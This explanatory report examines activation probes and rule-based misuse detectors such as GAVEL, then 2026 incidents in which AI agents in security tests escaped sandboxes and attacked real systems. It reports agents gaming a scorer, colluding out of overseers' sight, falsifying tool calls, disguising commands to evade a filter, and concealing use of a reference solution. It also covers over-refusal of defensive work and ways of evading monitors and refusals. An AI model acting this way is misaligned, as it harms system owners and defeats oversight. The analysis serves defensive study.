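An operator can edit a rule without training anything, as long as the detector already covers the elements the rule needs. Adding a new element requires collecting examples and retraining the detector. Running the detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral took per token.

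### Working through the phishing rule

The table applies the rule to three invented requests, assuming that the detectors follow the elements' written definitions.

| Request | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Rule fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email from "your bank" telling customers to follow a link and enter their password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
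| How do I reset my own bank password? (The model says to click "Forgot password" and enter an email address) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write an email asking our staff to follow a link and update their home address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The password question shares three of the four elements with the attack, but the rule clears it because the model is giving advice instead of writing a message for someone else. The rule does flag the staff email, which is just as harmless. Taken literally, the rule would also flag almost any newsletter with a link.

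In one real, harmless conversation from the paper, a user asked for ordinary queries in SQL, the language of most databases, and then for advice on speeding up a slow one. All the other methods in the comparison flagged the conversation as malicious. GAVEL did not, because its rule for SQL injection requires both query writing and malformed or illogical SQL, such as a condition that is always true. Of these, the conversation contained only query writing.

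Rules can also return a score, so that an operator can adjust their sensitivity. For a rule that requires $k$ elements with probabilities $P(c_1), \dots, P(c_k)$, the score is their geometric mean:

$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i)\right)^{1/k}$$

If the detector gives query writing a probability of 0.9 and malformed SQL a probability of 0.1, the score is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Using the geometric mean makes it harder for one strong element to compensate for a missing one.

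### How accurate the rules were

The team wrote rules for nine kinds of misuse: phishing, SQL injection, three kinds of scam, racist content, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, and conversations that reinforce delusions. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, and the team used 50 of the misuse conversations to set thresholds.

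The table compares GAVEL on Mistral 7B with three alternatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations cleared. The activation classifier is the most like an ordinary probe because it learns each kind of misuse directly from whole conversations. Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool use only the text.

| Method | Phishing: balanced accuracy | Phishing: false positives | SQL injection: balanced accuracy | SQL injection: false positives | All nine: balanced accuracy |
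|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 97% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 96% |
| Activation classifier | 82% | 35% | 97% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 99% | 0% | 89% | 3% | 93% |
| OpenAI moderation | 86% | 0% | 93% | 0% | 69% |

GAVEL has the best average but doesn't come first in either cyber category. Its advantage over the activation classifier on phishing is less impressive because the paper describes that classifier's training data as 9,000 malicious conversations, and a classifier that has never seen a harmless email can hardly learn to tell one from phishing. Adding harmless data isn't enough by itself, since another probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations still flagged 70% of the lookalikes. The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison, a probe trained on hard negatives, as Google's was.

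GAVEL's false positive rate was higher on ordinary conversations with an assistant. It flagged 8.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, a public collection of this kind, while the activation classifier flagged 3% and OpenAI's tool flagged none. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of a collection of everyday dialogues between people.

The design may explain the difference. UltraChat contains many writing tasks, and four of the nine rules need little more than "create content" and one or two other elements. The elements don't have to occur together, so a long conversation can satisfy a rule with an article in one turn and an unrelated instruction to click something ten turns later. Errors from separate rules also add up. Nine rules that each flagged a different 1% of conversations would together flag 9%.

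The paper's results vary even on the lookalikes. The rule for e-commerce scams has a false positive rate of 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in the experiment that tests which activations to use.

### Disguised text and other languages

GPT-4 was about as good as GAVEL at screening undisguised conversations. It caught 98% of the phishing, and GAVEL caught 95%. Rozenfeld and colleagues then tested three kinds of disguise, and two of them affected GPT-4 far more than GAVEL.

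- Padding the harmful text with unrelated material cut GPT-4's detection of phishing to 55% and of tax scams to zero. GAVEL still caught 97% and 86%.
- Instructions in the text that told the monitor to ignore its task also cut GPT-4's detection of phishing to 55%. GAVEL caught 96%. Its detector doesn't follow instructions, so there was nothing to override.
- Telling the model that writes the text to avoid detection had less effect on GPT-4, which still caught 91% of both phishing and tax scams. GAVEL caught 96% of the phishing but only 71% of the tax scams.

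The padding result arises because harmless text can't dilute a GAVEL element once it has appeared, much as extra text can't lower the score of a probe that takes a maximum. But the padding and the injected instructions both exploit weaknesses of a language model reading text, and neither was designed to defeat GAVEL.

The team also tested four of the rules in Spanish and Mandarin, using detectors trained only on English examples. GAVEL caught 98% of phishing conversations in Spanish and 90% in Mandarin, compared with 84% in English, and flagged no more than 2% of harmless conversations. This is good evidence that the detectors don't depend on English vocabulary, but three widely used languages are too few to support SC Media's description of activation analysis as "language-independent."

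GAVEL did less well on data from outside the project. The team built a tool that writes the elements, examples and rules from a description of the misuse. On a phishing category from an existing safety benchmark, the resulting rules caught 76% of cases, the lowest figure in the four external tests. The paper reports no false positive rates for these tests.

### Can a user contest the verdict?

When a rule fires, an operator can see which elements were present and which tokens triggered them. The sender of the staff email could therefore argue that an element was absent, or accept that all four were present and argue that the rule defines phishing badly. A single probe score gives no basis for either argument.

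Written rules also let outsiders find mistakes. The paper's readable version of the phishing rule lists an instruction to "grant" something, but the formula uses "provide", which is a separate element. A reader can quickly spot this mismatch, but a similar error in a probe's training labels could go unnoticed for years.

However, the rules explain a result only in terms of elements such as "create content". A neural network still detects each element, and its output is as opaque as any other probe's. The network may also have learned something different from what the element's name suggests. The comparison with GPT-4 gives some evidence of this. With the written definitions, GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections and 9% of those about SQL, but it flagged none without them. GAVEL uses the same definitions but flagged only 1% of the election conversations and 0% of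 the SQL ones.

The definitions are therefore probably too broad when read literally, and GAVEL's precision comes partly from what its detectors learned and how the team set the thresholds. That makes the detectors more useful, but users learn less from reading the rules. For example, they can't predict from the phishing rule whether GAVEL will flag a newsletter.

### Should the rules be public?

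GAVEL takes the idea of sharing rules from computer security. Snort checks network traffic against rules that describe known attacks, and YARA does the same for files that may contain malware. Defenders exchange these rules so that they don't each have to analyze every attack. In their conference slides, also titled *GAVEL*, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) complain that AI developers have nothing similar and solve the same problems in isolation.

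GAVEL's rules and example texts are easy to share because they are only text, but the trained detector, like any probe, works with only one model. The same rules and texts worked on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, although the smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier results. Reusing them would save a lot of work. But what a GAVEL rule matches depends on the detector, whereas a Snort rule matches the same traffic on every machine, so a model owner who adopts someone else's GAVEL rule would still have to measure its errors.

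Publication also helps attackers. Those who read the phishing rule can ask for an email that contains no link, request or personal details, and add those themselves. More seriously, the team has released its code and examples, so an attacker can train a similar detector on an open model and try different wordings in private until one passes. The attacker can't read a closed model's activations, but a wording that gets past the copy might also get past the closed model's detector.

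The paper comes closest to addressing this in its discussion of a "CE-level jailbreak", an attack that achieves its aim without activating the relevant elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that such an attack is difficult because the elements are part of the attack. For instance, a tax scam that never threatens the victim is much less persuasive. They didn't test such attacks and leave them to future work.

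The paper's argument is convincing when the model itself talks to the victim, because the model then has to make the threats. The argument is much weaker when the model only supplies material. Someone who wants a phishing email can get a harmless draft and add the malicious sentence by hand. Similarly, an attacker planning an SQL injection can ask for a well-formed query that reads a table of passwords, then work out separately how to insert it into a website's database request.

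Snort and YARA rules have the same weakness, and defenders publish them anyway. A rule that a careful attacker can evade still catches people who reuse old methods, and it forces others to do more work. Owners can keep some rules private, and Pankajakshan and colleagues show public and private rule sets side by side. Private rules would be harder to evade, but users couldn't contest them, so GAVEL would lose the other benefit claimed for it.

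### What a rule cannot express

Like a single-score probe, a rule can't distinguish authorized users from unauthorized ones. Companies often send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and the phishing rule fires on a request to write one of these emails just as it does on a criminal's request.

A developer could add an element for statements such as "my employer has approved this test" and write a rule that makes an exception when that element is present. But if the rule were public, attackers would know what to claim.

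## Attacks that no user asked for

GAVEL's phishing rule can be wrong about a user's authorization, and it is also based on the assumption that any attack was the user's idea. That assumption failed in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during security exercises, although the staff running the exercises did not want this. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed." A probe on these models could have correctly detected an attack, but it would have been wrong to blame the user for it.

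### What the prompts asked and what the agents did

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified flaw in practice software. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI switches off its cyber safeguards for this test and runs the agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some reached the internet on July 8, 2026, and between July 11 and 13 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

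OpenAI invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They identified the attack as outside their task, but expected it to help other agents cheat.

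OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Investigators who can read the agents' written reasoning still disagree about the motive, so a single score from a detector is unlikely to settle it.

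Anthropic found four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

| Incident | What the prompt asked | What the agents did | What the prompt didn't reveal |
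|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Exploit a given flaw in practice software | Broke into Hugging Face | Some tasks were probably impossible |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hack a fictional company | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security vendor's database | The internet connection was open |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat app | Attacked a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The real company existed and was within reach |
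| Anthropic's internal research model | Attack practice targets | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped after recognizing a real company's name | The practice target would shut down partway through |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Solve another exercise in the same environment | Disabled its own target by accident, tried eight times to give up, then broke into an outside system | The command for giving up did not work |

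Prompt screening could have detected that each task was offensive, but not that the agents would attack real systems. Whether they did depended on the facts in the last column and on decisions the agents made hours later.

### Detecting the exercise instead of the attack

OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on transcripts of the first three incidents in its investigation. All the classifiers fired within the first 7,000 tokens, during the instructions. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so these flags would have stopped the models long before they did any harm.

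However, the classifiers were reacting to a legitimate exercise and would presumably have flagged it even if the model had never left its practice target. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in security evaluations because they flag so much there.

Anthropic also scored the models' actions with probes, leaving out the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the public internet. A flag therefore didn't show when an exercise became a real attack.

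Each probe works on only one model, but the three transcripts came from different models. For at least some of them, Anthropic presumably had another model read the transcript and scored that model's activations. Those scores reflect how the second model processed the actions, and may not match the state of the model that chose them.

OpenAI's staff, who were not using probes, also had difficulty recognizing an unrequested attack during a test that assigned the model to attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious network activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

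A better way to recognize these incidents is to check what the agent connects to. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, but this search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for sandbox escapes reliably catch the behavior.

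### A model can be wrong about its authorization

The incidents show why a probe for whether the model considers an attack authorized would be unreliable.

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it had found was real, but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript, changing the evidence in some replays. The model acted against the company in about 69% of replays with no changes, and in 67% when a registration record showed that the business had existed for years. It did so in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator told the model to stay out. A probe could have correctly detected that the model believed it had permission, even though it did not.

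Mythos 5 is a harder case because its stated beliefs had little effect on what it did. In replays, Anthropic added evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. This raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence was unambiguous, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Detecting that the model suspected real harm would not have been enough to predict whether it would stop.

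### Probes for cheating

The behavior behind the Hugging Face attack is called *reward hacking*, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, has built probes to detect it. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. These rates cover much milder behavior than breaking into a company, including copying a solution from memory when the instructions said to solve the problem.

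The researchers used simple, artificial code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating. They computed it as a difference of averages, as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about computers that manufacturers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in actual use. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

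These examples are good evidence that the direction represents something like the idea of cheating, since neither resembles the training code. But they show that the direction also responds to descriptions of cheating, and a model that reads one isn't necessarily planning to cheat. A probe that uses this direction could therefore flag a model that is helping a teacher design a fairer exam.

Goodfire says its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and that they work well beyond their training data. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common cheating is. With the error rates of McKenzie and colleagues' probe, about 98% of flags would be correct if half of all runs involved cheating, but only one in 230 would be if cheating were as rare as attacks in the earlier example. A company would therefore learn little from tests where cheating is common about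 how far to trust the same probe on its customers' traffic.

Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause runs and to find broken tasks that encourage cheating, neither of which requires blaming a user. In OpenAI's evaluation, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A cluster of flags on such tasks would have been a reason to check whether they could be solved.

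### What the probes found in Mythos 5

Anthropic had already used probes to look for misbehavior while training Mythos 5. During most of post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves, it ran them on every transcript. The probes covered emotions and concerns such as dishonesty, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. Claude sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and staff reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but never used the scores to reward or penalize the model.

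Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter had rejected its first attempt. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would next check whether the network was reachable, but its next command disguised the web address. The tool described this as a trick to get past the filter. This description suggests that the model represented the command as a way around the rule, though the disguised address was already strong evidence of that.

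A probe's name may explain little about why it flagged something. In another case, a flag from a probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly led Anthropic to a coding agent that had found the reference solution to its task and used it without telling the user. A probe named "offensive cyber intent" could likewise respond to something other than what its developer meant it to detect.

The readings can also be wrong about the user. A writer working with Mythos 5 became furious about errors in a draft and sent the model abusive messages. In its visible reasoning, the model accepted the criticisms as correct. The description of its activations labeled the messages a manipulation attempt, although neither the writer nor the model had used such language. The writer was hostile, but treating the description as a finding about the writer's motives would mislabel an angry customer as a manipulator.

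Anthropic warns that the tool can invent content, so it doesn't treat the descriptions as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. Anthropic also applied the tool to the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious software. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of those steps the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

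A probe that works well on one misbehaving model can fail on another. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that probes detected a model trained to be bluntly hostile more than 95% of the time, but almost always missed one trained to justify nearly identical hostility as protective. Haralambiev concludes that the probes were detecting internal conflict rather than hostility itself.

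### Four sources of the same score

When a flag correctly detects an offensive state in the model, that state can have several causes. The user may want an attack, or may be writing fiction or teaching a class. A document the model reads may contain planted instructions. The model may also have come up with the attack plan itself while trying to finish a harmless task.

Suppose an assistant writes a command that would open a file of passwords on a server. The three-number probe from the earlier example, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, scores the activations at that point. The table gives four possible histories leading up to the command, with invented activations for each.

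| Source | What happened before | Activations | Probe output | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The user asked for a way into a former employer's server | (1.5, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.90 | Conversation history |
| A document | The user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a hidden instruction | (1, −1, 0.4) | 0.90 | A record of where each piece of text came from |
| Fiction | The user asked for a scene about a burglar who steals passwords | (2, 0.8, 0) | 0.90 | Tool calls, which would show that the assistant never ran the command |
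| The model | The user asked for a backup, and the assistant lacked permission to make one | (1.2, 0, 1.6) | 0.90 | The sequence of tool calls, including the failed backup |

The activations differ, but the weighted sum is 3.2 each time, so any threshold would flag all four or none.

A developer could train a separate probe to detect where an instruction came from, since the activations may still contain that information. But a planted instruction often works because the model treats it as a request from the user, and if the activations reflect this mistake, the probe will too. The surrounding software can record which text came from the user and which came from a web page, so the developer doesn't have to infer the source from activations.

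Training labels can make the confusion worse. Some of the training collections described earlier label prompt injections as malicious. When an agent reads an injection on a web page, that label is correct for the page but wrong for the user, who only wanted a summary.

The sources can also overlap. METR sampled 30 agents from the Hugging Face incident and found that nine had received assignments traceable to one coordinating agent. Those nine received part of the plan as text from another agent but still chose to follow it, so neither "planted instructions" nor "the model's own plan" fully describes the cause.

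Investigators can test a suspected source, such as a web page, by removing it and running the model again. If the score falls sharply, the source probably contributed to it. Anthropic used this kind of comparison when it replayed Opus 4.7, and showed that evidence about permission mattered more than evidence that the company was real. Rerunning the model takes time and computation, so the test is better suited to investigating a serious flag than to checking every request.

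More context can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the rate rose to about 50%. A monitor should give less weight to an agent's account of its own behavior than to an independent record of its actions.

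The agent must not be able to alter that record. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident. OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs available to its graders and monitors, but METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The examples METR found were small tests, but they show that a transcript may not be a reliable record of an agent's actions.

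### Stopping an action and accusing a person

A flag can justify stopping an action even when nobody knows who caused it. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is an attack, $H$ the harm if it goes ahead, and $C$ the cost of interrupting harmless work. Stopping it is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the attack would do 20 times as much harm as an interruption, stopping is justified once $p$ exceeds about 5%.

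The decision to accuse the user depends on the probability that the action is an attack *and* the user wanted it. Suppose 60% of flagged actions are attacks, and users asked for half of those. Stopping a flagged action is easily justified, but accusing the user would be right only 30% of the time, so a company that banned accounts because of the flag alone would usually punish users who hadn't asked for an attack. If a false accusation is four times as bad as failing to identify an attacker, the same calculation requires a probability above 80% before accusing the user.

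Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can intervene without making that accusation. A classifier checks proposed actions and can block one while letting the agent continue with something else. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action. In Anthropic's tests on the incident transcripts, auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again.

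The classifier would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. Requiring less evidence of an attack doesn't help if the monitor classifies the attack as permitted work.

Asking the user also provides evidence that the probe can't. A user who approves an action after a clear warning has taken some responsibility for it, and one who is surprised by the question can stop an agent that is misusing their accounts.

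## When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

A user who approves an action after a warning clearly wants it done, but may not be authorized to do it. Authorization depends on who owns the target system and what the owner has agreed to. A hired penetration tester has the owner's consent and a criminal doesn't, but identical requests from the two produce identical activations.

### One script, three users

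Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in its file-sharing software and releases a patch. Someone asks a model for a proof of concept, a script that shows whether a server still has the flaw. An administrator would run it on her own server before and after installing the patch to confirm that the patch fixed the flaw. A penetration tester would run it on a client's server and report the result. A criminal would run it on thousands of servers to find the unpatched ones.

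A test that confirms a patch works has to give a different result on the old version, usually by triggering the flaw, so the same script is also a proof of concept. A model developer therefore can't separate defenders from attackers by allowing patch tests and blocking proofs of concept.

The Amazon bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June produced code of this kind, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who had read the Amazon paper, describes its method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers told it to fix the code instead. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris was campaigning against the export controls, but she is right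 that this behavior is hard to remove. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so blocking requests to review code while allowing requests to fix it withholds very little.

The text of a request can change the probability that its sender is an attacker only if attackers and defenders tend to write different things. Suppose one in 1,000 people who want a proof of concept is an attacker. If both groups are equally likely to send the administrator's request, the probability stays at one in 1,000, even if the request is understood perfectly. If the request also asks for a way to hide the script from antivirus software, and attackers are 20 times as likely to add that, the probability rises to about 2%.

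*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend networks. Language models refused defensive requests containing security keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. Refusals also rose when users said they were authorized to do the task, though such a claim should change the odds of offensive intent very little, since anyone can type it.

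The paper suggests that the models treated the justification as a sign of manipulation. That would be a reasonable inference if attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, but the users in this sample were defenders. The keyword result is harder to excuse, because an attacker who learns the neutral wording benefits from it just as much as a defender does. Both results concern refusals by the models, not flags from probes, though a probe trained on similar labels could rely on the same cues. The paper calls for safeguards that analyze intent, but the administrator's script would give them no evidence of intent to analyze.

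### What 832 banned accounts reveal

If single requests from attackers and defenders look alike, a developer can check whether attackers' accounts look different over time. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. Together, the accounts used 482 techniques, and 560 of the accounts used a model to help write malware.

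The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The difference is probably small because a model can supply techniques that a novice has never learned. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score's correlation with the number of techniques was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in risk.

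The stage of the attack was more informative. Only 54 accounts used the model for *lateral movement*, or getting from one machine to others inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk as well. But the scoring system appears to give extra weight to lateral movement and similar techniques, which may explain part of this gap.

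The most dangerous attacker, a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, stood out for its automation. It received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques (30) as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Its operators had connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration-testing tools, and the model ran commands, exploited flaws, stole credentials and chose its next steps with human input at only a few points.

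These comparisons are all between attackers. A red team hired to imitate a full attack also moves between machines and steals passwords, and may automate the work with the same tools. Lateral movement can therefore help an investigator decide which attackers to deal with first, but it doesn't show that an account belongs to an attacker. To find out how well it separates attackers from defenders, Anthropic would have to run the same analysis on legitimate security accounts. The sample also leaves out any attackers Anthropic never caught.

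A risk score can be high even without malicious intent, because it adds its components (the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact) instead of multiplying them. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who accidentally builds an exploit that can spread by itself. If the components were multiplied, the absence of malicious intent would bring the score to zero, and nobody would look at the case.

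### Why one exchange is too little

The study recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, about 17 per account, but a classifier applied to a single exchange may be given only one of them. One exchange is sometimes enough to reveal the stage of an attack. For example, a user may ask how to list the accounts on a machine they have already entered, though they may have had permission to enter it. Automation is much harder to recognize, because each command looks like something a tester's software would send, and the evidence is in the sequence of commands.

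A monitor that tracks an account over time can combine weak signals. Suppose attackers are three times as likely as testers to set off a particular flag, and one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker. One flag raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Five independent flags multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, which raises the probability to about 20%. But flags on one account are rarely independent. A tester with a week-long assignment will set off the same flag every day for the same legitimate reason, so the fifth flag adds much less evidence than the first.

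Anthropic has expanded its probes to cover the techniques that were associated with high risk scores, and is developing signals for attacks in which the model carries out many steps by itself. These changes should help Anthropic find serious attackers sooner, but they will probably also flag more red teams.

### Blocking the work for everyone

The earlier rule for stopping an action also applies to requests. Refusing a request is worthwhile if the probability that it comes from an attacker exceeds $C/(C+H)$, where $C$ is the harm from refusing a defender and $H$ is the harm from helping an attacker. If one in 1,000 requests comes from an attacker, refusing is worthwhile only when $H$ is more than 999 times $C$. If nine in ten people who ask for ransomware are attackers, $H$ only has to be more than a ninth of $C$.

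*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic's policy in July 2026, separated "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, from "high-risk dual-use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. The safeguards blocked both by default, but approved users could have the block on dual-use work lifted.

Because Fable 5 blocks dual-use work for all its users, a criminal gains nothing by inventing a job or stealing a tester's account. The policy also made a public release possible. A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards robust enough for models this capable, that it knew of no other developer that had them, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave up much of the precision.

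This makes legitimate work harder for defenders. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one researcher complained that "even asking for a code review" set off the safeguards. Someone at an AI security startup defended the caution, arguing that a company can start strict and relax later. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that some legitimate security work might be routed away from Fable 5. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem in February, before Anthropic blocked anything.

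July's stricter classifier made things worse for defenders because it flags more harmless coding and debugging. Moussouris calls such tasks the daily work of defense in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She also expects that most organizations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos models.

These accounts show that false positives happen, but not how often. Google's selected probe flagged 6.71% of short lookalike requests, and the rate for security professionals who use Fable 5 is probably much higher, because Anthropic deliberately blocks much of their work.

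### Checking who is asking

Verifying users adds evidence that their prompts lack. Suppose a developer approves 90% of the defenders who apply and 1% of the attackers. If one in 1,000 applicants is an attacker, then about one in 90,000 approved users is. The developer can reasonably give approved users help that it would refuse to the public.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when three tiers replaced it. The tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, cover Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models but not Fable.

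| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations only | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower |
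| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only, with US government involvement in the review | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show a recognized credential, such as credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it registered at least a year ago, publishes information about its testing services, employs two certified testers and can supply evidence of recent work. Companies with their own red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

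Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier program for its most capable models, is more selective. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the program started with about 50 members in April and that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier.

OpenAI's program is larger. In April 2026, the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September. These totals don't show how many applicants the companies turned away.

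Lifting classifiers may not be enough to help approved users. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that surround the model, and Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine:

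- GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards completed 1.5%.
- The same model through Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialized model, completed 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference, so nearly all the refusals on this test must have come from the model's own training. Switching off a probe therefore won't necessarily unblock a verified tester. OpenAI built the test to measure how much less the new model refuses, so more ordinary defensive work would presumably show a smaller gap.

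### Who is left out

Anthropic's program isn't available on its free plan. A freelance penetration tester who applies as an individual can get only Defense Access, although penetration testing is in the tier above. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for caution about organizations, including laws that might let a government compel access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. OpenAI counts defense and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users, so it could trust an agency that Anthropic considers a risk.

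Neither program automatically allows firms to build products for their own customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service and so far accepts no products that let customers prompt the model.

Some defenders are also excluded by mistake. Anthropic said in July that it expected to reject some eligible applicants and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

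The main objection is that AI companies now choose which security firms can use the best tools. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The companies also sell the tools they restrict. A water utility with one part-time administrator would struggle to compete for access, even if it needs help more than a bank does. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, to be used over six months, to subsidized access, training and support for such defenders. This addresses the price, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

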